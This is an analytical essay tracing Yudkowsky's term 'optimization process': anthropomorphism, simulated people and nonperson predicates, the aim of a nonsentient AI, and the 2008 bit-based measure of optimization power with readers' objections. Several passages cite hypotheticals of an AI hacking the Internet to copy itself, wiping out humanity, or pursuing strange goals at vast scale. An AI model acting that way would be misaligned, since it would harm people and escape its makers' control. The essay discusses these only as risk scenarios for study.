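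Other commenters objected to treating minds as a kind of optimization process. Humans and animals daydream, grieve and follow habits, and much of this doesn't seem to be directed at any result. One commenter suggested that intelligence is a special ability that takes over when simpler responses aren't enough, and that people who call the whole mind an optimizer mistake a part for the whole. The reply was that an optimizer only has to make things somewhat better by some standard, not find the best option, and that it's hard to be sure any part of the brain fails to do this. But if any standard will do, the claim that minds are optimizers becomes trivial, as Roko had said of the idea that every agent maximises something.

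This objection counts more against the map than against the warning. If some minds are poor optimizers, "optimization process" leaves out much of what they are and would be a misleading name for a human being. The name might fit a self-improving AI better if self-improvement removed the parts that don't serve its goals. A commenter on *My Naturalistic Awakening* said he had seen no evidence that self-modifying minds tend to become such optimizers. Yudkowsky argued that a system with a fixed utility function would keep it, but this doesn't show that a mind without one would acquire one.

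### Machines that learn from human writing

In 2004, Yudkowsky was thinking of an AI whose designers would have to add any human quality deliberately. To make a language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, a computer instead adjusts a huge number of internal settings until the program is good at predicting the next word in a vast collection of text, most of it written by people. Representing how insulted people behave helps the program continue a letter from a man who has just been insulted. It can therefore write an angry letter even though it did not evolve, as humans did, from ancestors whose anger helped them survive.

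Two systems can behave alike because they share an evolutionary history, or because one was trained on the other's writing. His evolutionary argument leaves out the second reason, which can lead a machine to behave like a human. Someone who predicts a chatbot's next answer by asking what a helpful person would write is therefore using a fact about how engineers made it, and isn't making the magazine artist's mistake. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* goes further and argues that machine learning systems have so far used processes quite similar to those in humans.

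But the point about the fifteen training items in the argument with Hibbard applies here too. A program that has acquired a kind person's motives and one that is merely good at predicting what a kind person would write could produce the same text throughout training. They might behave differently in a situation unlike anything in the training text. Both theories predict fluent, human-like conversation, so observing it can't show which is right. A better test would be to describe a model in human terms, such as honest or vain, use that description to predict its behavior in circumstances far from its training, and check whether the prediction is more accurate than one based on the training alone.

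Yudkowsky now warns against two opposite mistakes. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, from the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, rejects both the idea of an AI that hates us and the idea of one that misunderstands its instructions like a runaway machine. It predicts that a superintelligence would do strange things nobody asked for, as a complicated result of its training, and would most likely be indifferent to people. It advises readers to judge an AI by how it was built and how it behaves, which is much the same advice as in 2006. However, the warning about runaway machines also applies to a careless reading of "optimization process".

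The 2004 phrase fits the training of a language model more obviously than it fits the trained program. Training steers billions of parameters into the tiny fraction of combinations that predict text well, just as natural selection steers genes. Whether the trained program steers anything is a separate question, as it is for the animals that natural selection produced.

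## Why was the system not supposed to be a person?

An AI could be conscious even if its psychology were nothing like a human's. It might never feel envy or want status but still suffer, and then it would matter how people treated it. Yudkowsky's warnings against anthropomorphism therefore don't settle whether the AI is a person. When he wrote about this question, he used "sentient", "conscious" and "person" almost interchangeably to mean a being that has experiences and therefore moral claims on others.

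In the 2004 essay, the question came up over people the AI might create inside itself while trying to predict real ones.

### Simulated people

The system needs a model of Fred to work out what he would want. In Question 5, readers asked what would happen if a model had to be so detailed that it became a person. To find out what Fred would think in fifty years, the system might then create a second Fred, let him live through those years, and delete him.

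Yudkowsky answered that he could imagine other people, at least roughly, without creating new ones in his head. He accepted that a ban on sentient simulations might limit how accurately the system could predict an individual, but hoped it could still predict a whole population well enough.

He was less confident about the ban's other effects, which might include biasing the forecasts. In an invented example, 40 percent of people favour a proposal and 60 percent oppose it, but half of the opponents would change their minds after a year of thought that the system isn't allowed to simulate. A full extrapolation would find 70 percent in favour, but the restricted one would find 40 percent, no matter how many people it covered.

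The ban might also stop the extrapolation from getting started, or block it on particular moral questions. His example was what counts as a sentient simulation. The system might need humanity's considered answer to know which simulations to avoid, but have to run those same simulations to get it. He had no solution, and ended with "Ask me again about this problem in a year."

Elsewhere in the essay he clearly assumed that people could wrong a simulated mind. He feared, for example, that a selfish majority might adopt a rule letting anyone with enough computing power create "innocent sentients" and torture them.

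### A test that can err in only one direction

Yudkowsky first discussed the problem at length four and a half years later, in *Nonperson Predicates*. He compared predicting people to predicting planets. Early astronomers used cycles that looked little like the real solar system. Later ones calculated where a simplified Uranus should be from moment to moment, and deduced that Neptune existed because the real Uranus strayed from that path. An AI predicting people might likewise move from rough rules to working copies of them. Its best model of Yudkowsky might answer that it was Eliezer Yudkowsky and seemed to have experiences, for much the same reason that he would.

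An AI looking for the best model also throws away the ones that predict badly. If those models are people, it might create and kill trillions of them without anyone intending it.

Yudkowsky argued that nobody knows how simple a sentient mind can be, so a young AI might create one by accident while modelling its programmers. This was his answer to the objection that an AI smart enough to create such a mind would be smart enough not to. He also argued that a model containing abstractions may still be conscious, because a part marked "abstract" is still part of a running computation, and the whole may be sentient. This weakens his own 2004 answer, which limited the forecasts to abstract properties of the outcome, because a forecast as abstract as "about 80 percent will agree" can still come from a very detailed computation.

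His proposed solution was a "nonperson predicate", a test the AI would apply to a model before running it. The test must return 1 for every person but may return either 0 or 1 for anything else.

A good test returns 0 only if a model is definitely not a person. It would return 0 for a formula that predicts banana sales from the price and the day of the week, so the AI could safely use that formula. It has to return 1 for a complete simulation of Fred's brain, which the AI then doesn't run. A 1 doesn't prove that a model is a person, because the test might also return 1 for a hurricane simulation that is too complicated to rule out. The AI would then lose a useful weather forecast, but nobody would be hurt.

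The test requires only enough of a theory of consciousness to recognise some things that definitely lack it. A test that returns 1 for everything also meets the definition, but it would leave the AI with no models at all. Yudkowsky admitted that he had no test better than a trivial one like this.

He hoped for a collection of tests, with a fast one to clear most models and more specialised ones for models of people. A model would be safe to run if any test returned 0. Relying on any single test makes the collection more useful but riskier, because one faulty test is enough to let a person through. If each of ten tests independently has a 1 percent chance of being faulty, there is nearly a 10 percent chance that at least one is.

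### Could anyone write such a test?

A commenter on the essay suspected that reliably detecting persons was impossible, like solving the halting problem. No program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Another commenter replied that a program can still recognise many programs that never stop, such as one that repeats a single step forever, and answer "I don't know" about the rest. Similarly, even if a perfect detector of persons is mathematically impossible, a cautious test that identifies only the obvious non-persons may still be possible.

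The test must handle more than the easy cases. According to a comment listed under Butnaru on LessWrong, it has to pass some very complex programs, including ones that model humans acceptably. It must also avoid creating a person while checking, so it can't run the model to see what happens.

Other readers doubted that being a person is a yes-or-no matter. One imagined taking a human apart atom by atom and asked at what point it would stop being a person. Programmers could set the threshold very low, so that the test returned 1 for anything that might be slightly conscious. But a lower threshold would also rule out more useful models. If an insect counted as a person, it is hard to see how a good model of Fred could be allowed.

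If the AI created people, saving a copy of each one and running the copies again later would prevent permanent death but not suffering. The commenter who suggested saving everything conceded this. To find out whether people like being burned, an AI could simulate Yudkowsky on fire, and restoring him afterwards wouldn't undo the pain.

Readers also asked why the programmers couldn't leave the whole question to the AI. The reply was that the AI would then have to understand consciousness "without ever simulating anything conscious". One commenter thought humans were better placed to do this because they can't simulate a person in enough detail to make that mistake. This is a good reason to solve part of the problem before switching the AI on, but it doesn't show that humans can solve it.

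One commenter, who called the AI "the RPOP", asked whether it would also need a test for persons if it was going to copy people into computers. The nonperson predicate can't serve as that test, because a result of 1 doesn't prove that the copy is still a person. Another reader answered that the AI could work out the second test later.

### From the simulations to the AI itself

If a program inside the AI can be a person, the AI might be one as well. Yudkowsky (2006) had already addressed this in *Creating a New Intelligent Species*, an essay in Terasem Movement's *The Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness*. He wrote that programmers who built even one artificial person would be creating a new intelligent species, which his parents had not done when they had him, and that they would owe that person a life worth living. He thought it would take far more skill to create such a person than to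 avoid creating one. He also thought it wrong to copy a human closely if there was another option, because evolution had left much darkness in human nature.

He gave three warning signs that a programmer was "trespassing on people territory": the AI starts to talk about the mystery of conscious experience and its own sense of self; it wants the public to recognise it as a person and resents exclusion for its own sake; or it learns through pleasure and pain and also has a complex, powerful model of itself.

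He didn't claim that these signs were enough to make something a person, and they are rough. A program could repeat what people say about consciousness because it had learned from their writing, not because it had the same reason to say it. He justified the third sign partly by saying that humans would begin to empathise with such a machine, which is a fact about humans rather than the machine. The signs are still useful to someone who wants to stay well away from the boundary but doesn't know where it is.

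Yudkowsky hoped to build "a powerful optimization process without creating a person". In the essays of December 2008, the aim was a "Very Powerful Optimization Process" that its makers could know was not a person. A later summary, *[SEQ RERUN] Nonsentient Optimizers*, lists simplifying many of the ethical issues as one reason for this aim. When someone asked Yudkowsky why he wanted to avoid creating a sentient AI, he gave the simplest of several reasons, which was that he wasn't ready to be a father.

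### The cheesecake people

Yudkowsky gave his strongest reason in *Can't Unbirth a Child*. He argued that someone with more power than they know how to use should do only what they must and avoid anything they can't undo, such as creating a person.

He imagined a lonely sentient AI that hacks the Internet and creates trillions of others like itself. They are peaceful, pay for their living space, and can be happy or sad. They also care strongly about making giant cheesecakes. Then they sue for legal rights and try to register to vote.

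If there were five billion humans and five trillion of these new people, humans would have about 0.1 percent of the votes. Yudkowsky asked whether humans should accept a galaxy that was 0.1 percent human flourishing and 99.9 percent cheesecake, or keep power and impose apartheid on people who had done nothing wrong. He found both choices dreadful and advised against creating trillions of people who care about cheesecake.

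The dilemma affects his 2004 proposal, in which the AI acts on the combined wishes of a population and someone has to decide who belongs to it. He proposed starting with the humans alive at the time and letting their extrapolated majority decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. If trillions of artificial people already existed, leaving them out of that first count would be much harder to defend.

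Even a single AI could cause the same problem. It might run a trillion threads of thought at once, each mattering as much as a human being. This "really big citizen" would outweigh the human species more than a hundred times over. Yudkowsky was willing to leave such moral questions to a superintelligence only if it was nonsentient, because the makers of a sentient one would have created the enormous citizen before they had any answers.

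One reader objected that cheesecake biases the story because it's a silly thing to want. The choice is less obvious if the new people want to fill the universe with as many happy minds as possible, but Yudkowsky's dilemma remains, because humans might still have to give up nearly everything they value. Another reader pointed out that ordinary parents also add people to the world whose values they can't foresee, but one child doesn't change who holds the majority.

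The argument is that programmers can make a nonsentient AI sentient later if that turns out to be right, but they can't make a sentient AI nonsentient without wronging someone. They therefore need to know that the first machine is nonsentient, which requires the missing test. A nonsentient superintelligence could still do irreversible things, such as covering the solar system with smiley faces. But as long as its makers are able to rewrite it or switch it off, they can do so without harming it.

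### Can a machine be this capable and not be a person?

Yudkowsky's example in 2006 was natural selection, which produces complicated organisms without being a person, so optimization doesn't always require one. But natural selection has no model of the world or of itself, and the AI he wanted would need both. It would have to understand its own code well enough to improve it, which is close to half of his third warning sign.

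Having information about itself doesn't make a program conscious. Some compilers can translate their own source code, and few people would think they are conscious. A self-improving AI would need to know much more about itself, since it would have to predict its own decisions and find out why it made mistakes. People do something similar when they reflect on themselves. Nobody knows how to test whether this can happen without experience.

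In a later discussion on LessWrong, one participant argued that it was impossible to build a useful AI that wasn't a person. He said a useful AI has to understand human language, which requires learning to think like a human. He also defined a person as a mind of roughly human intelligence that shows it through language. By that definition, every such AI is a person, whether or not it can suffer.

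His opponent answered with AIXI, the theoretical reward-maximiser, and said he would happily take its main algorithm apart to free a single simulated cow. AIXI is a reasonable example of a very capable system that few people would care about for its own sake. However, it would need unlimited computing power, so it doesn't show that the same would be true of a machine anyone could build. The opponent also granted that AIXI would contain persons, so the concern about simulated people would still apply.

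Yudkowsky conceded in 2006 that there might be no way to create a powerful intelligence without making it a person. In the 2008 essays, he gave stronger reasons to want one that was not a person, but he still lacked the test he needed to recognise it.

### Was this already his view in 2004?

The earliest explicit statement of the aim found so far is from 2006, two years after the terminology alert. In the 2004 essay he worried about simulated people, but he does not appear to say there that the AI itself must not be a person.

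Parts of the 2004 plan make more sense if the system isn't a person. Yudkowsky wanted the programmers to be free to stop the project at any point before the final decision, and wrote that "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." The AI was also supposed to shut itself down if humanity didn't want such a system. If it were a person, shutting it down might amount to killing someone. He discussed at length whether the programmers had the right to decide for humanity, but in those passages he didn't ask whether they had the right to switch off the AI. He may have assumed that it wasn't a person, or not considered the question.

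The LessWrong Wiki entry on the phrase links it to nonsentience. It describes an AI that is "nonanthropomorphic and nonsentient" but could still affect the future drastically and precisely, and it lists "Nonsentient Optimizers" among the related posts. But the entry was written after the 2008 essays, so it can't show what Yudkowsky meant in 2004.

No SL4 message found so far links the term "optimization process" to the AI not being a person. When Yudkowsky told Ames on 12 June 2004 that the AI was an optimization process, he was explaining how it related to humanity's volition, not whether it would be conscious.

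## How did "really powerful" become a measurable quantity?

The 2004 essay contains no way to measure the power of an optimization process. Yudkowsky explained what he meant by that power in a series of blog essays in 2008, and by the end of October he had a formula that measured it in bits, a unit of information.

### The jumbled car

In "Optimization and the Singularity", which now circulates as *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky began with the example of a car. He asked readers to imagine jumbling all its parts, or all its atoms, at random. The result almost certainly won't be anything a person could travel in, not even a wheeled cart. For someone who wants to travel, the car is therefore an extremely improbable object, and a powerful optimization process can produce objects this improbable.

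Yudkowsky described a mind's power as its ability to hit small targets in a large search space, which contains possible futures if the mind is planning and possible designs if it is inventing something. A target is small if a random choice from that space would be unlikely to hit it. A car is improbable in this sense, even though another car is no surprise once there is a car factory.

*Optimization*, from September 2008, uses the example of a Toyota Corolla, which is made of roughly 10²⁹ atoms. If someone tried a new random arrangement of those atoms every Planck interval, about 10⁻⁴³ seconds, many ages of the universe would pass before one formed a wagon. The Corolla isn't optimal, since a tiny share of the arrangements would be faster and safer cars. Yudkowsky still called it "optimized" because its designers had to hit a very small target to get a car that runs at all.

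When he gave this example in talks, someone usually told him that creationists make the same argument about getting a rabbit by shaking a box of atoms. He agreed that the rabbit wouldn't appear by pure chance. But creationists overlook natural selection, which keeps useful accidents and adds them up over billions of years.

### Predicting the airport but not the turns

A few weeks later, Yudkowsky turned to what people can predict about something they know is a powerful optimizer. In *Belief in Intelligence*, he imagines visiting a strange city, where a friend drives him to the airport. He can't predict at any intersection whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight. Yet he is confident that they will reach the airport, and would be just as confident if the friend lived across town and took completely different roads.

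People usually predict a distant event by working forward through the steps before it, as astronomers do with the planets. But if a coin shows heads and flips once a minute, we can tell that it will show heads after a hundred minutes without imagining each flip. We can work out which face it shows at minute 37 the same way. When a friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport, however, he can predict the destination but not the route. He only needs to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city.

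He had the same experience with chess. He would guess the same next move for Garry Kasparov as for an ordinary grandmaster, so his belief that Kasparov was the better player only affected his prediction of who would win. Natural selection produces these situations too, so he thought "intelligence" was too narrow a word for them. This gave him a reason to prefer "optimization process" that had nothing to do with anthropomorphism.

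One reader replied that a pinball takes an unpredictable path but always ends up in the hole at the bottom, and asked whether gravity was a genius. Another reader explained that you can work out that the ball will reach the hole if you know the odds that it will bounce left or right at each bumper. But the odds of each of Kasparov's moves aren't enough to predict that he will win, because you also have to know that he is trying to.

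Yudkowsky gave his own test in *Measuring Optimization Power*, published on 27 October 2008. He thought something was worth calling an optimizer if outside disturbances make its steps hard to predict but its narrow final outcome stays predictable, and if no simpler description works as well. A coin that always lands heads fails the test, because "it always lands heads" is a complete description. A rock rolling down a smooth hill also fails, which helps with the problem the rock posed for his original idea. But he admitted that the test depends on the observer, because a sufficiently powerful mind could predict a human as people predict a machine, without needing to think about what the human wants.

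### Counting the outcomes

To calculate optimization power, you first need a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes from worst to best and allows ties. Yudkowsky's example in *Aiming at the Target* is A < B ~ C < D ~ E, where "~" means two outcomes are equally good. The ordering doesn't specify how much better one outcome is than another.

You also need a measure, which gives every outcome a weight. If there are finitely many outcomes, you can simply count each as 1. Then take the outcome that the process achieved and add up the weights of all the outcomes ranked at least as high, including the achieved one. Divide by the total weight of all outcomes to get a share. The optimization power is minus the base-2 logarithm of that share:

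optimization power = −log₂(weight of outcomes at least as good ÷ total weight)

Suppose the five outcomes above have equal weights. If the process achieves D, then D and E are at least as good, so the share is 2/5 and the power is about 1.3 bits. If it achieves B, the share is 4/5 and the power is about 0.3 bits. If it achieves A, every outcome is at least as good, so the share is 1 and the power is zero.

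If a process achieves the fourth best of 1,024 equally weighted outcomes, with no ties, its share is 4/1,024, or 1/256, which is 8 bits. The best outcome would be 10 bits. Each extra bit halves the target size, so a process with 20 bits of power can hit a target of about one in a million. Yudkowsky used logarithms because the shares soon become too small to handle. For example, you would have to shuffle the letters of a book far more than a trillion times to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

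If only the weights change, so that the top four outcomes together carry half of the total, the process still achieves the same fourth-best outcome, but its power is now 1 bit instead of 8.

The weights therefore matter as much as anything the process does. Yudkowsky wanted them to reflect how likely each outcome would be without optimization, which someone has to imagine. Suppose the drive to the airport passes ten intersections, with three ways to go at each, making 59,049 possible routes. If 59 of them end at the airport, a driver who gets there has hit a target of about one in a thousand, which is about 10 bits. But the passenger believes that they are almost certain to arrive. If he used his real beliefs as the weights, the airport's share would be nearly 1 and the driver's power nearly zero. He has to imagine the car without the driver's skill. It might turn at random, follow the heaviest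 traffic, or stay parked, and each assumption gives a different number.

Yudkowsky believed that a highly optimized outcome is strong evidence that an optimizer produced it. A reader correctly pointed out that this doesn't always follow. If every optimizer that might be around would achieve at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit outcome is evidence *against* an optimizer, even though chance produces an outcome that good only once in 1,024 tries. Bayes' theorem compares the probability of the outcome with an optimizer to its probability without one, and the formula gives only a version of the probability without one.

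Another reader was puzzled by what happens when a machine does the same job twice. If a puzzle has eight possible states and a machine always leaves it in the single best one, the result is worth 3 bits. Solving the puzzle again brings the total to 6 bits, because the bits of independent results add up, but it seems odd to conclude that the machine has become twice as powerful. The reader suggested calling the original number the "pressure" exerted on one occasion, and defining power as the average pressure to expect from the machine.

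### Intelligence as efficiency

Yudkowsky distinguished optimization power from intelligence. He had once heard a senior AI researcher propose measuring an AI's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory input, which seemed backwards to him because those are resources the AI uses. In *Optimization*, he suggested measuring intelligence by dividing a system's optimization power by the resources it uses. That is why he called evolution stupid even though humans still can't build a butterfly. Evolution has used millions of species and billions of years, and human engineers are catching up quickly with much less.

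The day after he published *Measuring Optimization Power*, he added breadth as a condition, defining intelligence as efficient optimization across many domains. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither can do the other's job, whereas a human can watch both and build a dam with a honeycomb structure. The chess computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov, but it could do nothing outside chess. Kasparov could have won by knocking the computer off the table if the rules had allowed any method. *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, a later summary, also mentions dividing by the amount of optimization that went into making the system instead of by resources.

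The distinction between optimization power and intelligence answers an objection from a reader called Nominull, who noted that a man who loses his limbs can do less to shape the world but isn't any less intelligent. Yudkowsky agreed that the man has less optimization power. If the man can still get what he wants without limbs, he must be very intelligent.

The economist Robin Hanson thought that dividing by resources "really won't do". He preferred a production function, which gives the output for every combination of inputs and so shows how much more a system would achieve with a little more of each. Yudkowsky answered that it is hard to say how much "output" there is in a scientific hypothesis or a design for a new drug.

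A simple calculation supports Hanson. Suppose a program tries options at random and keeps the best. After 1,024 tries it will typically have found something in the top 1/1,024, which is 10 bits, or about 0.01 bits per try. After about a million tries it will have 20 bits, or about 0.00002 bits per try. Dividing by the number of tries makes the same program seem about 500 times less intelligent because it ran for longer.

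The definition wasn't entirely new. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky quoted several definitions by other AI researchers. Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum defined intelligence as the power to find an adequate solution rapidly in what appears beforehand to be "an immense search space". Their definition includes power, a large space and limited time, but no formula. Yudkowsky had admired Lenat's work since at least 2002, so he may have got part of the idea from it, but nothing found so far shows that he did.

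### Easy problems with high scores

Shane Legg objected that the size of a target is a poor measure of how hard it is to hit. A tiny target in an enormous space is trivial to find if the whole space slopes toward it, while a larger target in a smaller space may be practically impossible to find if nothing guides the search. Another reader, Phil Goetz, gave an example in which the space can grow indefinitely without making the problem harder. A simpler version is finding the smallest number in a list. If the list runs from 1 to 1,024, answering "1" counts as 10 bits, and if it runs to 1,048,576, the same answer counts as 20.

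A commenter called Toby compared two ways to fill a file with 10 million bits. The first is to make every bit match its neighbours, which means all 0s or all 1s. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible files qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization. The second is to produce a file that plays as a pleasant song. Many more files qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, even though this task takes talent and a beginner can write a program for the first in a few lines.

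Yudkowsky replied that the first task is easy only for someone who sees the pattern. Someone who didn't, and could only submit files and hear whether they were right, would find it the harder of the two. A different mind might find singing easy and identical bits a struggle. People don't notice the work their own brains do, so they give no credit for solving a problem when the solution seems obvious. He distinguished between how difficult a problem feels, how much optimization power it takes to produce the result, and how much intelligence was used. He thought the same habit explained why people say AI has made no progress, since they compare a program with solutions that are obvious to humans rather than with random noise.

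Yudkowsky used checkers to argue against the view that solving a problem takes no optimization power once somebody knows a sure way to do it. A program had recently been written that provably plays perfect checkers from the standard starting position, so on this view, playing checkers would take no more optimization power than water needs to run downhill. Some readers thought he held this view himself, and one objected that a known solution doesn't erase the work of producing it. Yudkowsky agreed, and considered the program the most powerful possible optimizer for checkers, though not necessarily the most efficient.

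This is consistent, but it doesn't fully answer Legg. Yudkowsky had introduced the measure in *Optimization* as a way "to quantify the power of a mind or mindlike process". Legg replied that something with a very high score should then be a powerful mind, yet a very simple program on modest hardware would get an enormous score on problems like Goetz's and clearly isn't a powerful mind. Yudkowsky could say that the program is powerful in one narrow domain and not intelligent, but then a high score alone is no reason to be impressed by a machine or afraid of it.

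One reader, David, suggested repairing the measure by averaging scores over many landscapes. A program that only walks uphill will find the top of a single hill as well as any other program, but in a mountain range it gets stuck on the nearest peak, so a better searcher will have a higher average. Yudkowsky made a similar point to Legg, saying he wouldn't bother to call something an optimization process unless it reached the same goal from different starting points.

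### Time and Armstrong's query

Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter on the essays, complained that the formula leaves out the number of tries and the time taken. He thought the resulting number depended mostly on the size of the problem, and asked why Yudkowsky called it "power" and not "factor". If time and computation don't count, exhaustive search, which checks every option and picks the best, usually scores highest.

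The argument resumed in May 2012, when Stuart Armstrong, an AI risk researcher, asked in *How to measure optimisation power* whether everyone agreed on a fully defined measure. He had found a version of Yudkowsky's formula on the LessWrong Wiki and wasn't sure what a "million random tries" meant. He also noted that the formula measures how hard a solution is to find but not how good it is. An AI isn't dangerous if its solution is only slightly better than the human one, even if that solution is ten thousand bits harder to find.

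One answer was that a small gain from extra bits of optimization power reflects the problem, not the AI. Suppose a solution's value is its chance of success, and half of all solutions have at least a 99 percent chance. One bit is enough to find one of these, and another hundred bits can add at most 1 percentage point.

Tyler repeated his objection about exhaustive search, but Armstrong thought it was mistaken. The formula scores the outcome that a system actually achieves. If an AI will be smashed in a year unless it produces something, and its exhaustive search would take longer than that, it scores zero. The score therefore already reflects limits on time and memory. Tyler conceded that this part of his objection was "largely ineffectual", but said that the limits still have to be written down, because the same search would score differently after ten minutes than after ten years. Armstrong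 accepted this. He thought a particular system, with its code, hardware and power supply, could have a score, but an algorithm alone could not.

Another commenter again raised the issue of difficulty, by comparing two problems. Finding the number that must be added to 5 to make 12 takes only subtraction, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding values that make a long logical formula true. If the problem sizes are chosen correctly, a random guess is equally likely to solve either one. A pocket calculator that solves the first therefore scores as high as a machine that solves the second, though the second machine would transform computing.

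Nobody in the discussion produced the agreed measure Armstrong had asked for. Some recommended Legg's work on testing agents across many randomly generated environments. In November 2012, *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* still treated the 2008 version as informal and set out to formalise it.

### Refrigerators

A LessWrong reader objected that counting states is the same as measuring entropy, or physical disorder, so refrigerators and oil refineries would count as very powerful optimizers. The reader saw nothing frightening about a machine that cools things, even one big enough to cool Antarctica.

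Cooling a kilogram of water from 20°C to 5°C divides the number of possible microscopic arrangements of its molecules by about 2 to the power of 2 × 10²⁵. If colder water ranks higher and every arrangement counts equally, a refrigerator that does this has about 2 × 10²⁵ bits of optimization power. By the same measure, a playwright who wrote the best possible text of 150,000 characters, using only 26 letters and a space, would have about 700,000 bits.

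Yudkowsky had seen the connection with entropy himself. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, he imagined a switch that determines whether the world survives. Forcing it into the right position removes one bit of disorder from the switch, but under the second law of thermodynamics that bit must go elsewhere, perhaps into a photon of waste heat. Nobody cares about the photon, so by human preferences the universe is now better ordered. He concluded that optimization is possible only because preferences concern some features of the world and not others.

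This suggests measuring only the features that the preferences are about. If the refrigerator's outcomes are whole temperatures from 1°C to 32°C, all equally weighted, then reaching 5°C means a share of 5/32, or about 2.7 bits. The formula works equally well whether we describe the same refrigerator by its molecules or by its temperature. So when someone calls a machine "really powerful" because of its bits, the first thing to ask is how they divided up the possible outcomes.

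Another reader proposed asking how much you could change a refinery's circumstances before it stopped producing good fuel. An ordinary refinery needs suitable crude oil, while a perfect one could turn rubbish from a landfill into something valuable. This test is close to Yudkowsky's "cross-domain" condition and explains better than the bit count why a refrigerator isn't frightening.

### Whose preferences?

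The formula requires a ranking of outcomes. A human could in principle provide one, but natural selection can't. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky proposed inferring a process's preferences from some of the evidence, using those preferences to infer how powerful it is, and then testing both inferences against what it does next.

Hanson replied that almost any behaviour can be explained as the optimization of some preferences. Suppose 30 coin flips produce a random-looking sequence. You could claim that a mind wanted exactly that sequence and credit it with 30 bits of power, but describing what it wanted also takes 30 bits, which is no shorter than listing the flips. Yudkowsky's test was whether describing a mind's preferences and power shortens the *total* description of events. The explanation of the coin flips fails this test, but "he is driving to the airport" is a short description that predicts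 a great deal. Yudkowsky also thought that most optimizers keep the same preferences for longer than people spend watching them, and that similar things, such as humans, tend to want similar things.

People can sometimes recognise optimization without knowing its ultimate purpose. If explorers found alien machinery wired with flexible high-temperature superconductors, they could tell that somebody had found an excellent way to carry electricity, whatever the aliens used it for. But a process with circular preferences, like Fred's for tea, coffee and juice, has no ranking to infer, and Yudkowsky said that it isn't optimizing as it goes round the cycle.

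The need for a ranking is awkward because it made Yudkowsky's definition depend on "preference", only a month after he had objected to the word "goal" as mentalistic. One reader of *Aiming at the Target* tried to define "preference" without mentioning minds, and got no further than "that which an optimization process selects for". This defines each term by the other, and the reader worried that it would make everything count as an optimization process. Richard Kennaway accused Yudkowsky of anthropomorphism for saying that nobody can drive to the supermarket without planning. Kennaway had written a simulated robot that walks over rough ground and hunts for food, and he knew that it did no planning because he had made it.

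The ranking in the formula is just an ordered list. An observer can write one for natural selection, putting genes that leave more copies at the top, without supposing that anything wants them there. A ranking also doesn't imply wisdom or second thoughts, the connotations Yudkowsky disliked in the word "goal". People are more likely to return to talking about minds when they have to guess the ranking, because the easiest way to guess is to ask what they would want in the machine's place.

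### What connects the number to the 2004 phrase?

Yudkowsky's wording in *Optimization* is close to that of the terminology alert. He wrote that the notion of a "powerful optimization process" is "necessary and sufficient" for discussing an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. If a machine hacks into the Internet, builds molecular nanotechnology and wipes humanity out of the solar system, he argued, people die even if they insist that it isn't really intelligent. The phrase let him discuss what a machine can do without arguing about whether it is intelligent. That would have been a good reason for the new name in 2004, but he gave it four years later.

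The 2004 essay contains part of the idea. Yudkowsky mentioned an "invariant optimization target", so he already thought of optimization as having a target, but he didn't discuss the target's size or compare it with chance. He may have had something like the later measure in mind when he wrote "really powerful", but that is an inference.

One reader of *Optimization* asked whether it makes sense to speak of a "really powerful optimisation process" under the new definition. A person who can build a car today could build only a litter or a wooden bicycle on a desert island, so the reader wondered how much of the power is really theirs. Yudkowsky answered that this was partly why he said "optimization processes" and not just "optimizer", since a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science as well as its builders. The reader then imagined two identical computers buried on the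 Moon, each running software that could make it an "RPOP", but only one with enough energy within reach to get out. Only that one is powerful if power means what a system achieves, but the two are equal if it means what a system could achieve given the chance. "Really powerful" in 2004 seems to have had at least partly the second meaning, because Yudkowsky was warning people about a machine that nobody had built.

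He also used "optimization power" differently in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, where it means the work a process puts in to produce better designs. He thought natural selection had applied roughly constant power to our ancestors, and that a self-improving AI would be different because its better designs would include better versions of itself. This sense is closer than the formula to the "recursively self-improving" process of 2004, but it is a rate of work, not the improbability of a result. One later commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* admitted having confused power with effort for years.

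The formula can give a low score to an AI that fits the 2004 phrase. The clearest example, from the same discussion, is an AI whose only goal is to make sure that a certain coin doesn't land heads the next time someone flips it. It vaporises the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere, a vast structure that captures a star's energy, so that it can keep checking that the coin is gone. Its ranking has just two kinds of outcome, each with a weight of about half, so it has exerted only about 1 bit of optimization power.

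The score would also understate the abilities of the machine Yudkowsky hoped for in 2004. He guessed that humanity would want it to accept any outcome that was good enough. If it ranked the best 256 of 1,024 equally weighted outcomes as equally good, it could never score more than 2 bits, while a machine with the same abilities that ranked one outcome above all the others could score 10 bits.

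## How did later writers use optimization power?

Later writers mostly used the term "optimization power" without the formula. The Institute's staff used it for a machine's general ability to achieve goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used it for the effort that goes into improving an AI. The few people who went back to measuring optimization power in bits found that the 2008 formula can rank choices in the wrong order.

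### The machine superoptimizer

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), a chapter written for the Institute, Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm gave several reasons why "intelligence" might be a bad word for powerful machines. They noted that researchers disagree about what the word means, and that it has caused bitter public arguments. The word also brings to mind traits that a machine need not have. In the psychological studies they cited, laypeople thought of intelligent people as self-confident, socially competent, careful and less likely to be dishonest. People in China tended to include modesty and perseverance. Muehlhauser and Helm thought this was partly because people like intelligence, so they expect other good qualities to come with it.

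Experts can also make the mistake of treating machine intelligence as if it were human intelligence. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall suggested that machines may turn out more moral than humans, partly because criminals tend to have lower IQs. Muehlhauser and Helm replied that machine intelligence has little to do with IQ, or with the human minds and societies that might explain the link between IQ and crime.

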